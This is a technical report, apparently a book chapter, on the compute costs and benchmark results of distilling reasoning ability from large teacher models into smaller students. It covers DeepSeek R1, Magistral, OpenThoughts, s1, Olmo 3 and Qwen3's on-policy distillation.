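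These figures leave out the fine-tuning of the six small models, early experiments on other chips, and above all the pretraining of V3-Base. DeepSeek pretrained that model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the 6N rule takes 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% of the H800's peak speed, that is more than two million GPU hours, about fifteen times the total in the table.

Whether to count any of this toward the small models depends on whether the teacher has other uses. DeepSeek had built V3 as a chat model and wanted R1 as a product in its own right, so by the rule that Busbridge and colleagues found for such teachers, distillation added 5,000 hours of sampling plus the fine-tuning. A company without a strong model of its own would have to count the teacher's training too, unless it used someone else's model.

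The teacher was fixed, so machines built for serving models could have generated the dataset. That would have saved little money, since the whole job cost $10,000.

The reinforcement learning runs used far more inference than creating the dataset did. If sampling took 70% of their time, the low end of the earlier measurements that Gholipour and colleagues cite, it used about 99,000 GPU hours, twenty times as many as the dataset. This sampling is harder to move elsewhere because the model's weights keep changing. R1-Zero wrote 8,192 answers at a time, and DeepSeek used each batch for 16 updates, so the sampling software needed new weights for a 671-billion-parameter model 650 times in 198 hours, or about every 18 minutes. DeepSeek avoided transferring the weights to other GPUs by having the same ones alternate between sampling and training.

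### Fewer operations, more hours

The two formulas for counting operations give a surprising result here. Generating the kept tokens took

2 × 37 billion × 4.3 billion = 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The largest Qwen student has 32 billion parameters, so one pass over the data takes

6 × 32 billion × 4.3 billion = 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

DeepSeek made two or three passes, for a total of 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training this one student therefore took five to eight times as many operations as generating the text it learned from. However, it took fewer GPU hours. DeepSeek does not report how long the fine-tuning took, but at an assumed 40% of an H800's peak of about 990 trillion operations a second, it would have taken 1,200 to 1,700 GPU hours, compared with 5,000 for making the data.

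| | FLOP | H800 GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the kept tokens | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 5,000 (reported) |
| Fine-tuning the 32B student | 1.7–2.5 × 10²¹ | 1,200–1,700 (at 40% of peak) |
| Fine-tuning all six students | 6.9–10 × 10²¹ | 4,800–7,200 (at 40% of peak) |
| Pretraining V3-Base | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 million (at 40% of peak) |

In 5,000 hours, an H800 running at full speed could do 1.8 × 10²² FLOP. The kept tokens account for less than 2% of that. The memory bottleneck in decoding probably explains most of the gap. A mixture of experts makes the bottleneck worse because different tokens use different experts. The system has to keep all 671 billion parameters loaded, even though each token uses only 37 billion.

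Rejected traces also explain some of the gap, because they used GPU time but are not counted in the 4.3 billion tokens. If half of the traces passed, the true number of sampling operations was twice as high, and the chips ran at about 3.6% of their peak. Sampling would have taken as many operations as fine-tuning the 32B student only if between one trace in five and one in eight had passed, which seems low for this teacher.

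Other omissions are smaller or have the opposite effect. The 5,000 hours probably include running V3 to judge and rewrite answers. DeepSeek reused some of the general samples, so it did not have to generate all the tokens, though general samples make up only 6% of the total. The formulas also ignore attention, which matters mainly for the longest traces. None of this is likely to change the conclusion, but the 40% is an assumption, and a badly tuned training run might reach only half that.

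Once the dataset exists, each additional student requires only its own fine-tuning, so the average compute per student falls as more are trained. Fine-tuning all six took roughly as many GPU hours as sampling, and DeepSeek had needed the same dataset for R1 anyway.

### Scores by size of student

DeepSeek fine-tuned four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and two of Meta's Llama models on the full dataset. Guo and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to raise the models' scores substantially, but they left it out to show what distillation could do alone.

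| Model | Fine-tuning FLOP, two passes | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 7.2 × 10²⁰ | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B | 3.6 × 10²¹ | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
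| The teacher (stage 2 model) | | 74.0 | 95.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

In competition mathematics, the 32B student came within a point and a half of its teacher, and the 14B student was not far behind with less than half the training compute. Even the 1.5B student scored three times as high on AIME as GPT-4o, then one of the best models that answered without long reasoning, but it did much worse than GPT-4o in science and coding. Science scores probably lagged because small models store fewer facts and only about 1% of the dataset's tokens came from science questions.

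The students differ in prior training as well as size. The two smallest Qwen students started from versions that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, while the 70B Llama had already gone through instruction training. That may be why the 70B student was only slightly ahead of the 32B one on MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench and behind it on AIME. DeepSeek published no scores for the six models before fine-tuning, so the table doesn't show how much each one gained.

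One paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), does compare a student with its starting model. The 7B student had a higher pass@k than the Qwen model it came from at every k tested, which suggests that it had learned to solve problems the Qwen model could not.

In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) tested how much long reasoning traces help. They had one teacher, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, answer the same questions with its reasoning mode on and off, then trained Qwen2.5 students of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on one set of answers or the other. The reasoning traces were 5 to 20 times as long as the ordinary answers, so they took more compute to generate and train on, but they usually produced better students of the same size. The 14B student averaged 74.7% on open-ended mathematics with the traces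 and 53.6% without them.

At equal training compute, however, training a larger student on short answers usually worked better than training a smaller one on traces. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7B student trained on short answers needed only a fifth of the training compute to match a 3B student trained on traces. Traces came closest to being worth their extra compute on open-ended tasks and in students of at least 7 billion parameters. With a mathematics-only dataset, they lowered the 0.5B student's score even in mathematics. AIME is the kind of open-ended test that favours long traces, so DeepSeek's AIME scores probably overstate how much the same compute would improve performance on other work.

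### Distillation against reinforcement learning at 32 billion parameters

Instead of distilling from a teacher, a developer could apply reinforcement learning directly to a small model. DeepSeek tried this on Qwen2.5-32B, the pretrained model it also used for the 32B student. It ran GRPO for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, coding and science questions, with the same number of answers per step as for R1-Zero. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the distilled model scored 72.6%. Their averages over the four benchmarks in the last table were 58.45% and 71.55%.

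Reinforcement learning did even worse on smaller models. DeepSeek's early attempts with a 7B model and a 16B mixture of experts produced no meaningful improvement on AIME, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. A later run on Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3%. The distilled 7B model, which was built on the next generation of Qwen, scored 55.5%.

The distilled model probably took less compute to train as well. DeepSeek does not report GPU hours for the 32B reinforcement learning run, but 10,000 steps of 512 answers make at least 5.1 million answers. At an assumed average of 5,000 tokens each, sampling and training on them would have taken about 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Distillation took 2.0 to 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, including generating the teacher tokens that were kept. Reinforcement learning would have used around three times as many operations, with a higher share of them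 in slow decoding.

That comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. R1-Zero and R1 took 142,000 GPU hours to train, though not all of the R1 hours came before the traces were generated. The experiment shows that a developer with access to a strong reasoning model should distill from it. It can't show that distillation takes less compute to create reasoning ability in the first place, because that ability came from reinforcement learning on a larger model. Guo and colleagues consider distillation economical, but say that going past human ability may still require stronger pretrained models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

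### How good was the reinforcement learning?

The 13-point gap also depends on how well DeepSeek trained the lower-scoring model. Five months later, the French company Mistral ran a similar comparison with its own models and found almost no gap. Its report, *Magistral* (2025), describes three versions of the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3: one trained by reinforcement learning alone, one by distillation alone, and one by distillation followed by reinforcement learning. The teacher, Magistral Medium, was a larger model that Mistral had trained without traces from any other reasoning model, and it scored 73.6% on AIME 2024, nearly the same as DeepSeek's teacher.

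| % correct | DeepSeek 32B, RL only | DeepSeek 32B, distilled | Mistral 24B, RL only | Mistral 24B, distilled | Mistral 24B, distilled, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 65.8 | 65.4 | 70.7 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 95.4 | 93.2 | 95.9 |
| GPQA | 55.0 | 62.1 | 68.8 | 63.4 | 68.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 46.4 | 52.2 | 55.8 |
| Average | 58.45 | 71.55 | 69.10 | 68.55 | 72.65 |

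On these four tests, reinforcement learning was very slightly ahead. Over all nine results that Mistral reports, distillation leads by an average of 60.71 to 58.91, but two of the nine are majority votes, in which the model answers each AIME problem 64 times and the most common answer counts. Without those two, distillation leads by 54.2 to 53.8. Distillation did better in coding, and reinforcement learning did better in science.

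DeepSeek's and Mistral's distilled models ended up three points apart, while their models trained only by reinforcement learning were more than ten apart. Most of the difference between the two experiments therefore comes from the reinforcement learning or the models it started from. DeepSeek started from a raw pretrained model, and Mistral from one that had already gone through instruction training. In a related experiment, Mistral's 24B starting checkpoint already scored 32.2% on AIME 2024.

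Mistral also changed the training method. It dropped groups of answers that were all right or all wrong, which give GRPO no training signal, and loosened a limit on how quickly unlikely tokens can become more likely. It kept 38,000 of about 700,000 mathematics problems, choosing those that were neither too easy nor too hard. Mistral first had an older model try each problem 16 times, then trained a 24B model on the problems that looked suitable. It used this stronger model to reassess the difficulty of the whole collection, because the older model had probably failed many problems that were hard but solvable.

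That selection was a large inference job. About 500,000 problems passed the format checks, so 16 attempts at each make 8 million attempts in a single round of grading, compared with 5.3 million in R1-Zero's whole training run. The grading models were frozen, so serving hardware could have handled all of it. Good reinforcement learning can need as much offline sampling as distillation, but to choose problems rather than write solutions.

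Mistral got part of its distillation data with almost no extra compute, because many of the traces were correct answers that Magistral Medium had already written during its own reinforcement learning. Mistral left out the short ones from early in training, took more from problems that the model seldom solved, and had the finished model answer a further set of public questions. A company that has just trained a large reasoning model already has millions of attempts saved from that training.

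The best of the three Mistral models combined the two methods that DeepSeek compared as alternatives. Distillation gave the small model a start, and reinforcement learning then added 5.3 points on AIME 2024 and 4.1 on average.

### The same base model, trained further

QwQ-32B, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in March 2025, is stronger evidence that distillation alone did not reach the limit of what a 32B model could do. Alibaba (2025) says it built the model on Qwen2.5-32B, the same base model as DeepSeek's 32B student. *Compact Reasoning*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives QwQ-32B's scores as 79.5% on AIME 2024 and 63.4% on LiveCodeBench. Those scores are about seven points above the distilled student on AIME and six on LiveCodeBench, and close to those of R1, which scored 79.8% and 65.9%.

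The model card for QwQ-32B, Qwen's *QwQ-32B*, lists both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Compact Reasoning* describes reinforcement learning as the model's only training, which would make it a strong argument for reinforcement learning over distillation. Qwen writes in the announcement that reinforcement learning began from a "cold-start checkpoint", which normally means a model that has already trained on some reasoning traces, as in DeepSeek's first stage. Qwen does not say where the traces came from or how many there were.

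Like Mistral's third version, the model supports the conclusion that reinforcement learning can lift a 32B model well past the 72.6% achieved by fine-tuning on R1's traces, at least after some initial fine-tuning. DeepSeek's 47.0% was therefore not the limit for reinforcement learning at this size. Distillation still had a large advantage for small developers, because it needed only a public dataset or a teacher to sample from, and one ordinary fine-tuning run with no sampling inside the training loop.

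### Models of this size in 2026

By 2026, models with about 30 billion parameters far outperformed both R1 and its distilled models. Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3.6-27B, from April 2026, scores 87.8% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 62.1% for the distilled 32B model and 71.5% for R1. It also fixes 77.2% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 49.2% for R1, although the two companies used different test software. Qwen reports 94.1% on the 2026 AIME, so a test that separated good reasoning models from weak ones in early 2025 now leaves models of this size little room to improve.

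These scores reflect better pretraining, longer reinforcement learning and any distillation used, so they do not show how much each contributed. Developers of models this size now also compete on coding and running costs. Faisal (2026), in *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini*, describes a 26-billion-parameter model that the American company Thinking Machines Lab released on November 20, 2026. It runs on a Mac with 32 GB of memory and beats the newer Qwen3.8-27B on coding tests at about a sixth of the cost per task.

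## OpenThoughts, s1 and Olmo 3: what more traces and other teachers buy

DeepSeek released its six distilled models but not the 800,000 samples used to train them, so outside researchers had to generate their own reasoning traces. Several groups then published their data and experiments, including those that failed. Readers can use these results to estimate how much a student gains when a developer samples more traces, filters them differently or switches teachers.

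### From imitating style to imitating working

In 2023, such projects looked unpromising. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* examined open models trained on the outputs of proprietary ones such as ChatGPT. These models picked up the style and followed instructions better, but they fell short in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers rating the replies had trouble noticing these weaknesses. The paper concluded that a company could protect its lead by pretraining a strong base model.

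Chat replies mostly present a conclusion, while a reasoning trace also includes the wrong turns and checks that came before it. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, tested how much this extra text contributes. They took 12,000 traces written by Alibaba's QwQ-32B and removed the self-reflection, such as passages with "wait" or "but wait", which cut the average length from about 11,600 tokens to 328. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, on each version separately. It averaged 51% across AIME 2024, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench with the full traces and 29% with the stripped ones. It had scored 37% before fine-tuning, so training on the stripped traces made it worse.

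Some of the 2023 criticism still applies. Guha and colleagues also gave distilled models several versions of a simple word problem, changing the details but not the method needed to solve it. A 32-billion-parameter student solved two versions nearly every time but almost never solved another. Results varied just as much for students that had also gone through reinforcement learning, and much less for OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini.

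### A thousand traces

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* that a large student model can need very little data. They chose 1,000 questions for difficulty, diversity and quality, paired each with a reasoning trace, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the pairs. The model beat o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the original traces came from Google's Gemini, and a later version, s1.1, replaced them with traces from DeepSeek-R1.

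Part of the score came from extra computation during the test. When the model was about to end its reasoning, the software could append the word "Wait", which made it continue and often correct a mistake. This technique, called budget forcing, raised the AIME 2024 score from 50% to 57%.

Even at 10,000 tokens per trace, 1,000 traces would contain only 10 million tokens, about 1/400 of DeepSeek's dataset. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the ability to reason was latent in the pretrained weights. If so, pretraining produced most of the capability, and training on the traces taught the model to use it by reasoning at length.

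Smaller models seem to need far more examples. The first dataset in the OpenThoughts series had 17,000 traces from R1, and the 7-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 14.3% on AIME 2024, slightly below the 15.0% of the model it started from. Models trained on later versions scored 29.3% with 114,000 examples, 60.7% with about a million, and 69.0% with 1.2 million. The questions and the teacher also changed, so dataset size does not explain the whole rise.

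Pretraining also affects how well a student performs after distillation. Guha and colleagues trained two models of similar size on the same 100,000 traces. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B went from 15.0% to 54.3%, while Meta's Llama-3.1-8B went from 4.7% to 37.0%. Llama gained 32 points, compared with Qwen's 39, and finished 17 points lower.

### The OpenThoughts3 recipe

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to build OpenThoughts3, a dataset of 1.2 million examples. Each time, they changed one step of the recipe, produced 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them, and averaged its scores over eight benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers in the experiments on every step but the last.

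1. **Finding questions.** They compared 27 sources of coding questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science. The best coding source gave an average of 38.8% and the worst 21.6%. Questions written by people had no consistent advantage over questions written by models.
2. **Mixing sources.** For coding, the two best sources together gave 41.3%, while the best sixteen gave 36.4%. Quality mattered more than variety.
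3. **Filtering questions.** For coding, they kept the questions that a small OpenAI model rated hardest. For mathematics and science, they kept those that drew the longest replies from another one. Compared with choosing at random, this added about 4 to 6 points in mathematics and coding.
4. **Repeating questions.** They removed duplicate questions in mathematics and science, then had the teacher answer each remaining question 16 times.
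5. **Filtering answers.** They tried many filters and used none.
6. **Choosing a teacher.** They replaced R1 with QwQ-32B.

The finished dataset has 850,000 examples in mathematics, 250,000 in coding and 100,000 in science. Each question has 16 answers, so these 1.2 million examples cover only about 75,000 questions.

The repetition experiments kept the total number of examples fixed, so 16 answers per question meant one-sixteenth as many questions. The average score for science without duplicates was 36.2% with 16 answers per question and 35.0% with one. Developers who run short of good questions can therefore keep sampling new answers to the ones they have. Yuan and colleagues found in 2023 that repeated sampling soon stopped producing new solutions to grade-school problems, but traces of 10,000 tokens probably leave more room for variation.

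Filtering the answers brought little benefit, which is harder to explain. For each filter, the researchers sampled 63,200 answers and kept 31,600. In mathematics, training on a randomly chosen half gave an average score of 41.6%, compared with 40.0% for a half that a GPT model had checked for correctness. Some filters helped slightly in coding and science, but training on all the answers worked about as well.

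Filtering for correctness may remove too many hard questions. R1 solved over 75% of the questions rated easiest and under 57% of those rated hardest, so the filter leaves a larger share of easy ones. A trace that ends in a wrong answer to a hard question can also contain many useful steps. However, larger students may be more sensitive to errors. On the earlier 114,000-example dataset, filtering for correctness lowered a 7B student's average from 45.0% to 41.9% but raised a 32B student's from 62.1% to 64.5%.

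Without a filter, the acceptance rate is 100% and every token the teacher generates goes into training, so sampling uses as little compute per training token as it can. Skipping the filter works for a single round with a strong teacher, but models that train on their own output for many rounds still benefit from strict checks.

The final student, OpenThinker3-7B, averaged 55.3% over twelve benchmarks. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model averaged 42.9%, and two models that other developers had trained further from it with reinforcement learning averaged 52.9% and 51.6%. At this size, better traces and more of them did at least as well as a smaller dataset followed by reinforcement learning. The reported 20.5-point lead over DeepSeek's model on GPQA Diamond is probably inflated. The comparison uses a score of 33.2% for that model, but DeepSeek reported 49.1%, and Guha and colleagues measured 48.8%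 in a separate experiment.

The training also weakened the model's safety behaviour. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the original Qwen model gave fully harmful answers 14.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for OpenThinker3-7B. The dataset contained no safety examples, and within the OpenThinker series, each model that was better at reasoning was also less safe.

### Why the strongest model may not be the best teacher

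QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1 despite being slightly weaker overall and much weaker in science. R1 beat it by 9 points on GPQA Diamond and by 22 on JEEBench, a set of questions from Indian engineering entrance exams.

| Teacher | Its own average, 12 benchmarks | Student's average, maths traces | Student's average, coding traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.3 | 41.6 | 42.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 64.2 | 44.2 | 44.2 |
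| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45.2 | 30.6 | 29.0 |

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus matched R1 on AIME 2024, at 76.0%, but its students did far worse than R1's. In coding, this was partly because Phi often left out the tags that mark where a program begins, so the test software counted its answers as wrong. Students trained on its coding traces scored 0.5% on coding tests. The missing tags can't explain the gap in mathematics, where Phi's students scored 49.0% and R1's scored 64.8%.

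Switching teachers also changed the results with the 1,000 questions from s1. The student scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 when trained on traces from Anthropic's Claude 3.7, and 56.7% when trained on traces from either R1 or Gemini. On AIME 2025, it scored 60.0% with R1's traces and 26.7% with Gemini's, though that exam has only thirty problems.

Guha and colleagues don't establish why some teachers work better. The reason may be that a student learns most from text that is not too different from what it might write itself. QwQ-32B and the student both came from the Qwen2.5 family, which fits this explanation. So does the finding by He and colleagues that a 4B model learned more from its own correct solutions than from R1's.

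Bansal and colleagues argued in 2024 for sampling more from a smaller teacher at the same compute budget. OpenThoughts also found that a weaker teacher can be better, but it didn't repeat their test, since R1 and QwQ-32B need nearly the same compute per token. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and QwQ-32B uses 32 billion. R1 needs much more memory, however, because it must keep about 21 times as many parameters loaded. A company could therefore run copies of QwQ on one or two GPUs each, wherever its serving fleet had spare capacity.

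A student can also surpass its teacher on a narrow task. Guha and colleagues had R1 classify US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither, and it was right 73.9% of the time. They sampled five traces for each of 2,000 opinions and kept those that agreed with the majority answer. Training on these traces raised a 7B Qwen model's accuracy from 27.1% to 81.9%. Filtering with expert labels instead of majority votes gave 82.8%. The majority answer from five samples is more reliable than a single answer, so in this case extra inference improved the training data without outside labels.

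### Long traces in small students

Long traces take more compute at every stage, and small students handle them badly. Boizard and colleagues found that their students' traces were 1.5 to 2 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones, with the largest ratio in the smallest model. Small students often pursued dead ends or restated the problem. Cutting off long traces early saved compute but lowered accuracy enough to cancel the benefit.

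Training only on mathematics traces also damaged other abilities in small students. On general open-ended tasks, a 0.5B student scored 31.8% after training on short mathematics answers and 8.2% after training on traces for the same questions. For a 14B student, the scores were 70.8% and 69.2%.

On open-ended mathematics, training a larger student on short answers had only a modest advantage over training a smaller one on traces. A 1.5B student trained on traces needed 1.6 times as much training compute to match a 7B student trained on short answers. This advantage shrank as students grew. The paper is inconsistent about students of 7B and above. In one passage, none of those trained on traces matched short-answer training at equal compute, but in another, they overtook it on open-ended tasks. The break-even point for these tasks is probably near 7B.

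A developer can combine short answers and traces. When Boizard and colleagues trained students on short answers first and used traces for only the last quarter of the examples, the students kept most of the gain in open-ended mathematics. Shuffling the two kinds together, with 25% to 50% traces, improved the students' mathematics while their answers stayed short.

Another option is to shorten the traces before training. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) had two large teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, each produce about 283,000 correct traces, mostly for medical and algebra questions. Two other models then rewrote every trace, cutting it to an average of 9% to 21% of its original length. The researchers trained four students on the different versions, in 48 runs. The table gives overall accuracy for the runs that used the Qwen teacher and updated all of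 the student's weights.

| Student | Full traces | Compressed by Llama-3.3-70B | Compressed by Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53.2 | 48.1 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 66.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6 | 83.4 | 81.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5 | 76.9 | 75.4 |

Full traces gave the highest accuracy in every configuration, with both teachers. Compressing the traces lowered accuracy but made training 2.0 to 7.6 times as fast and the students' reasoning 3 to 19 times shorter. Rewriting the traces usually worked at least as well as cutting them off at the same length, especially for weaker students. Removing the reasoning altogether worked worst, with the 9B student scoring 78.1% at best. When training updated all of its weights, it scored 55.0% and almost never stopped writing before the token limit.

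Compression doesn't reduce the compute spent on sampling, because the teacher still has to write the full trace, and it adds a second model that has to read it. The Qwen teacher uses 17 billion parameters per token, so a 70-billion-parameter compressor needs about four times as many operations to read a trace as the teacher needed to write it. The compressor can read tokens in parallel, though, which uses the hardware more fully. Every run used the same questions, so the study doesn't show whether a developer could recover the lost accuracy by spending the saved training compute on more examples.

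### How far imitation goes before reinforcement learning

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, measured the contribution of each stage of post-training separately. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, which published the training data and intermediate versions as well as the finished models. The reasoning models went through three stages:

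- supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples, with QwQ-32B writing most of the traces and DeepSeek-R1 writing those for chat, safety and a few smaller categories;
- direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one;
- reinforcement learning, which the team later extended to make Olmo 3.1.

| Olmo 32B, % correct | SFT | DPO | RL | Longer RL (3.1) |
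|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| GPQA | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |

Imitation provided most of the mathematical ability. The pretrained 32B model scored 43.8% on MATH and the fine-tuned one 95.6%, although the two tests used different prompts and the pretrained model had already seen some reasoning traces. The later stages together added less than a point on MATH and about 7 points on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning improved instruction following much more than math. Copied traces had taught the model little about following instructions, and a program can check whether a response meets each constraint.

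The later gains also took a lot of compute. One fine-tuning run used 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 9,200 GPU hours, and the team ran four to find the best learning rate. The extension that produced Olmo 3.1 took 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU hours. It added 3.8 points on AIME 2024, 5.6 on AIME 2025 and 20.5 on IFBench, and scores were still rising when the team stopped. In the 32B reinforcement learning setup, 20 of the 28 servers only generated attempts, and the other eight spent three quarters of their time waiting for them. The fine-tuning figure excludes the compute used to generate the traces, but a large part of the traces already existed in OpenThoughts3.

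Fine-tuning on traces helped even when the final model was meant to answer briefly. A 7B chat model that started from the fine-tuned reasoning model averaged 47.8% over ten benchmarks, compared with 44.5% without that stage, and its answers were barely longer.

Training on more traces from a teacher eventually stopped helping. Ettinger and colleagues took a fine-tuned 7B model that averaged 70.3% and trained it further on traces from Qwen3-32B, a model that averaged 83.2%. The student's average fell to 64.5%, and its score dropped on every benchmark. They suspect that these traces were weaker than the ones the student had already learned from.

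The student could no longer learn from these traces directly, but they were still useful for preference training. The team paired each trace with an answer from Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model that takes very little compute to sample from and averaged only 35.1%. They then used DPO to train the student to prefer the larger model's answer, which raised the student's average to 72.9%. The DPO models also solved more AIME problems at least once in up to 32 attempts, so the training did more than make existing successes more reliable.

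### What another doubling buys

Guha and colleagues report scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on three sizes of their final dataset.

| Traces | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 70.8 | 24.6 | 36.2 | 36.7 |
| 12,000 | 34.0 | 84.0 | 45.6 | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| 100,000 | 54.3 | 89.0 | 51.0 | 43.7 | 59.5 |
| 1.2 million | 69.0 | 90.0 | 53.7 | 64.5 | 69.3 |

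The average score rose by roughly 2.7 points per doubling of the number of traces, both from 12,000 to 100,000 (about 3.1 doublings) and from 100,000 to 1.2 million (about 3.6). The rate held steady partly by chance, because changes on individual benchmarks offset each other. The gain per doubling fell from 6.6 points to 4.1 on AIME and from 1.8 to 0.8 on GPQA Diamond, but rose from 1.0 to 5.8 on LiveCodeBench. The smallest run also used different training settings and only complete traces.

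Each doubling takes twice as much compute as the one before. At 11,600 tokens per trace, going from 600,000 to 1.2 million traces adds about 7 billion tokens. Writing them with QwQ-32B takes 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and training the 7B student on them for five passes, as was done here, takes 1.5 × 10²¹. Going from 12,000 to 24,000 traces takes a fiftieth of that compute for about the same average gain. Machines built for serving could do all the sampling, which accounts for less than a quarter of the total compute.

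A larger student can be a better use of compute than more traces. On the same four benchmarks, DeepSeek's distilled 14B model averaged about 10 points more than its 7B model. That took twice the fine-tuning compute and no new traces, although the larger model also takes more compute to pretrain and run. The gain from size shrank quickly, with the 32B model averaging only 2.6 points more than the 14B one.

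QwQ-32B averages 80.6% on these benchmarks, 11 points above its best 7B student. At 2.7 points per doubling, the student would need about 20 million traces to match it, and generating them would take around 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. The student already matches QwQ on MATH-500, so further gains would have to come from the other three tests. Olmo's scores fell after training on Qwen3-32B's traces, which suggests that plain imitation might stop helping well before 20 million traces.

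## Qwen3: a teacher that grades the student's own attempts

A student trained on a teacher's traces gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. After one mistake, it must continue from text unlike its training data, which makes another mistake more likely. Lu calls this compounding error and considers it especially harmful in long answers. Even a student that diverges from the teacher once every 10,000 tokens on average has only a 37% chance of finishing a 10,000-token trace without diverging.

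Saved text can cause trouble even when it is the model's own. Lu sampled answers from Qwen3-32B and fine-tuned the same model on them, which should on average have changed nothing. Its instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. Lu's possible explanation is that each batch is a small sample whose proportions are slightly off, so the first updates move the model a little, and from then on the saved answers come from a model that no longer exists. (Zhang and colleagues did improve coding models with their own unchecked answers, but they had deliberately shifted the sampling first.)

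In on-policy distillation, the student writes new attempts throughout training and the teacher only scores them, so the training text reflects the student's current behavior. Alibaba's Qwen team used this method for the small models in its Qwen3 family, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares its compute use directly with that of reinforcement learning.

### How the scoring works

Each training step goes like this:

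1. The student attempts a batch of problems, and the software records the probability it gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher reads each attempt in one parallel pass and computes the probability that it would have given to the same token after the same text.
3. Each token gets a score, log p_T − log p_S, where p_T is the teacher's probability and p_S is the student's. The score is negative if the teacher finds the token less likely than the student does.
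4. The optimizer makes tokens with high scores more likely and tokens with low scores less likely. The changed student writes the next batch.

Averaged over the tokens the student might pick, the score is the negative of a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ_v p_S(v) · [log p_S(v) − log p_T(v)],

where v runs over every token in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise, so raising the average score brings the student closer to the teacher.

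Suppose the student is partway through an algebra problem and only three next words are possible.

| Next word | Student | Teacher | Score (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "divide" | 60% | 20% | −1.10 |
| "factor" | 30% | 70% | +0.85 |
| "so" | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The divergence is 0.6 × 1.10 − 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.405. If training moves the student's probabilities to 40%, 50% and 10%, the divergence falls to 0.11. Simple versions of the method score only the word the student wrote, which gives a noisy estimate that is right on average.

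Training on the teacher's traces minimises the forward divergence instead, which averages over the teacher's choices. If the teacher gives two approaches equal probability and the student's probability for one of them approaches zero, the forward divergence grows without limit. The reverse divergence never exceeds 0.69, because the student rarely samples the neglected approach. Reverse KL therefore puts only a limited penalty on a student that settles on one good method. It also can't teach a token that the student never samples. Lu relies on ordinary fine-tuning to make the student likely enough to sample new tokens, and on on-policy distillation to choose among them.

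In one of Lu's examples, a small Qwen model answered a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as if it were pure arithmetic, overlooking that the ice would melt. The larger teacher model gave its lowest scores to the tokens that began the calculation. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding tokens. A reward for correctness would have scored all of these tokens the same.

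### Qwen's comparison

Qwen put its two largest Qwen3 models through four stages of post-training, including two of reinforcement learning. It used a shorter process for the six smaller models, which range from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. They first trained on text that larger Qwen3 models had written, with reasoning mode both on and off. Then they wrote their own answers and were trained to match the next-token probabilities that Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B gave for those answers.

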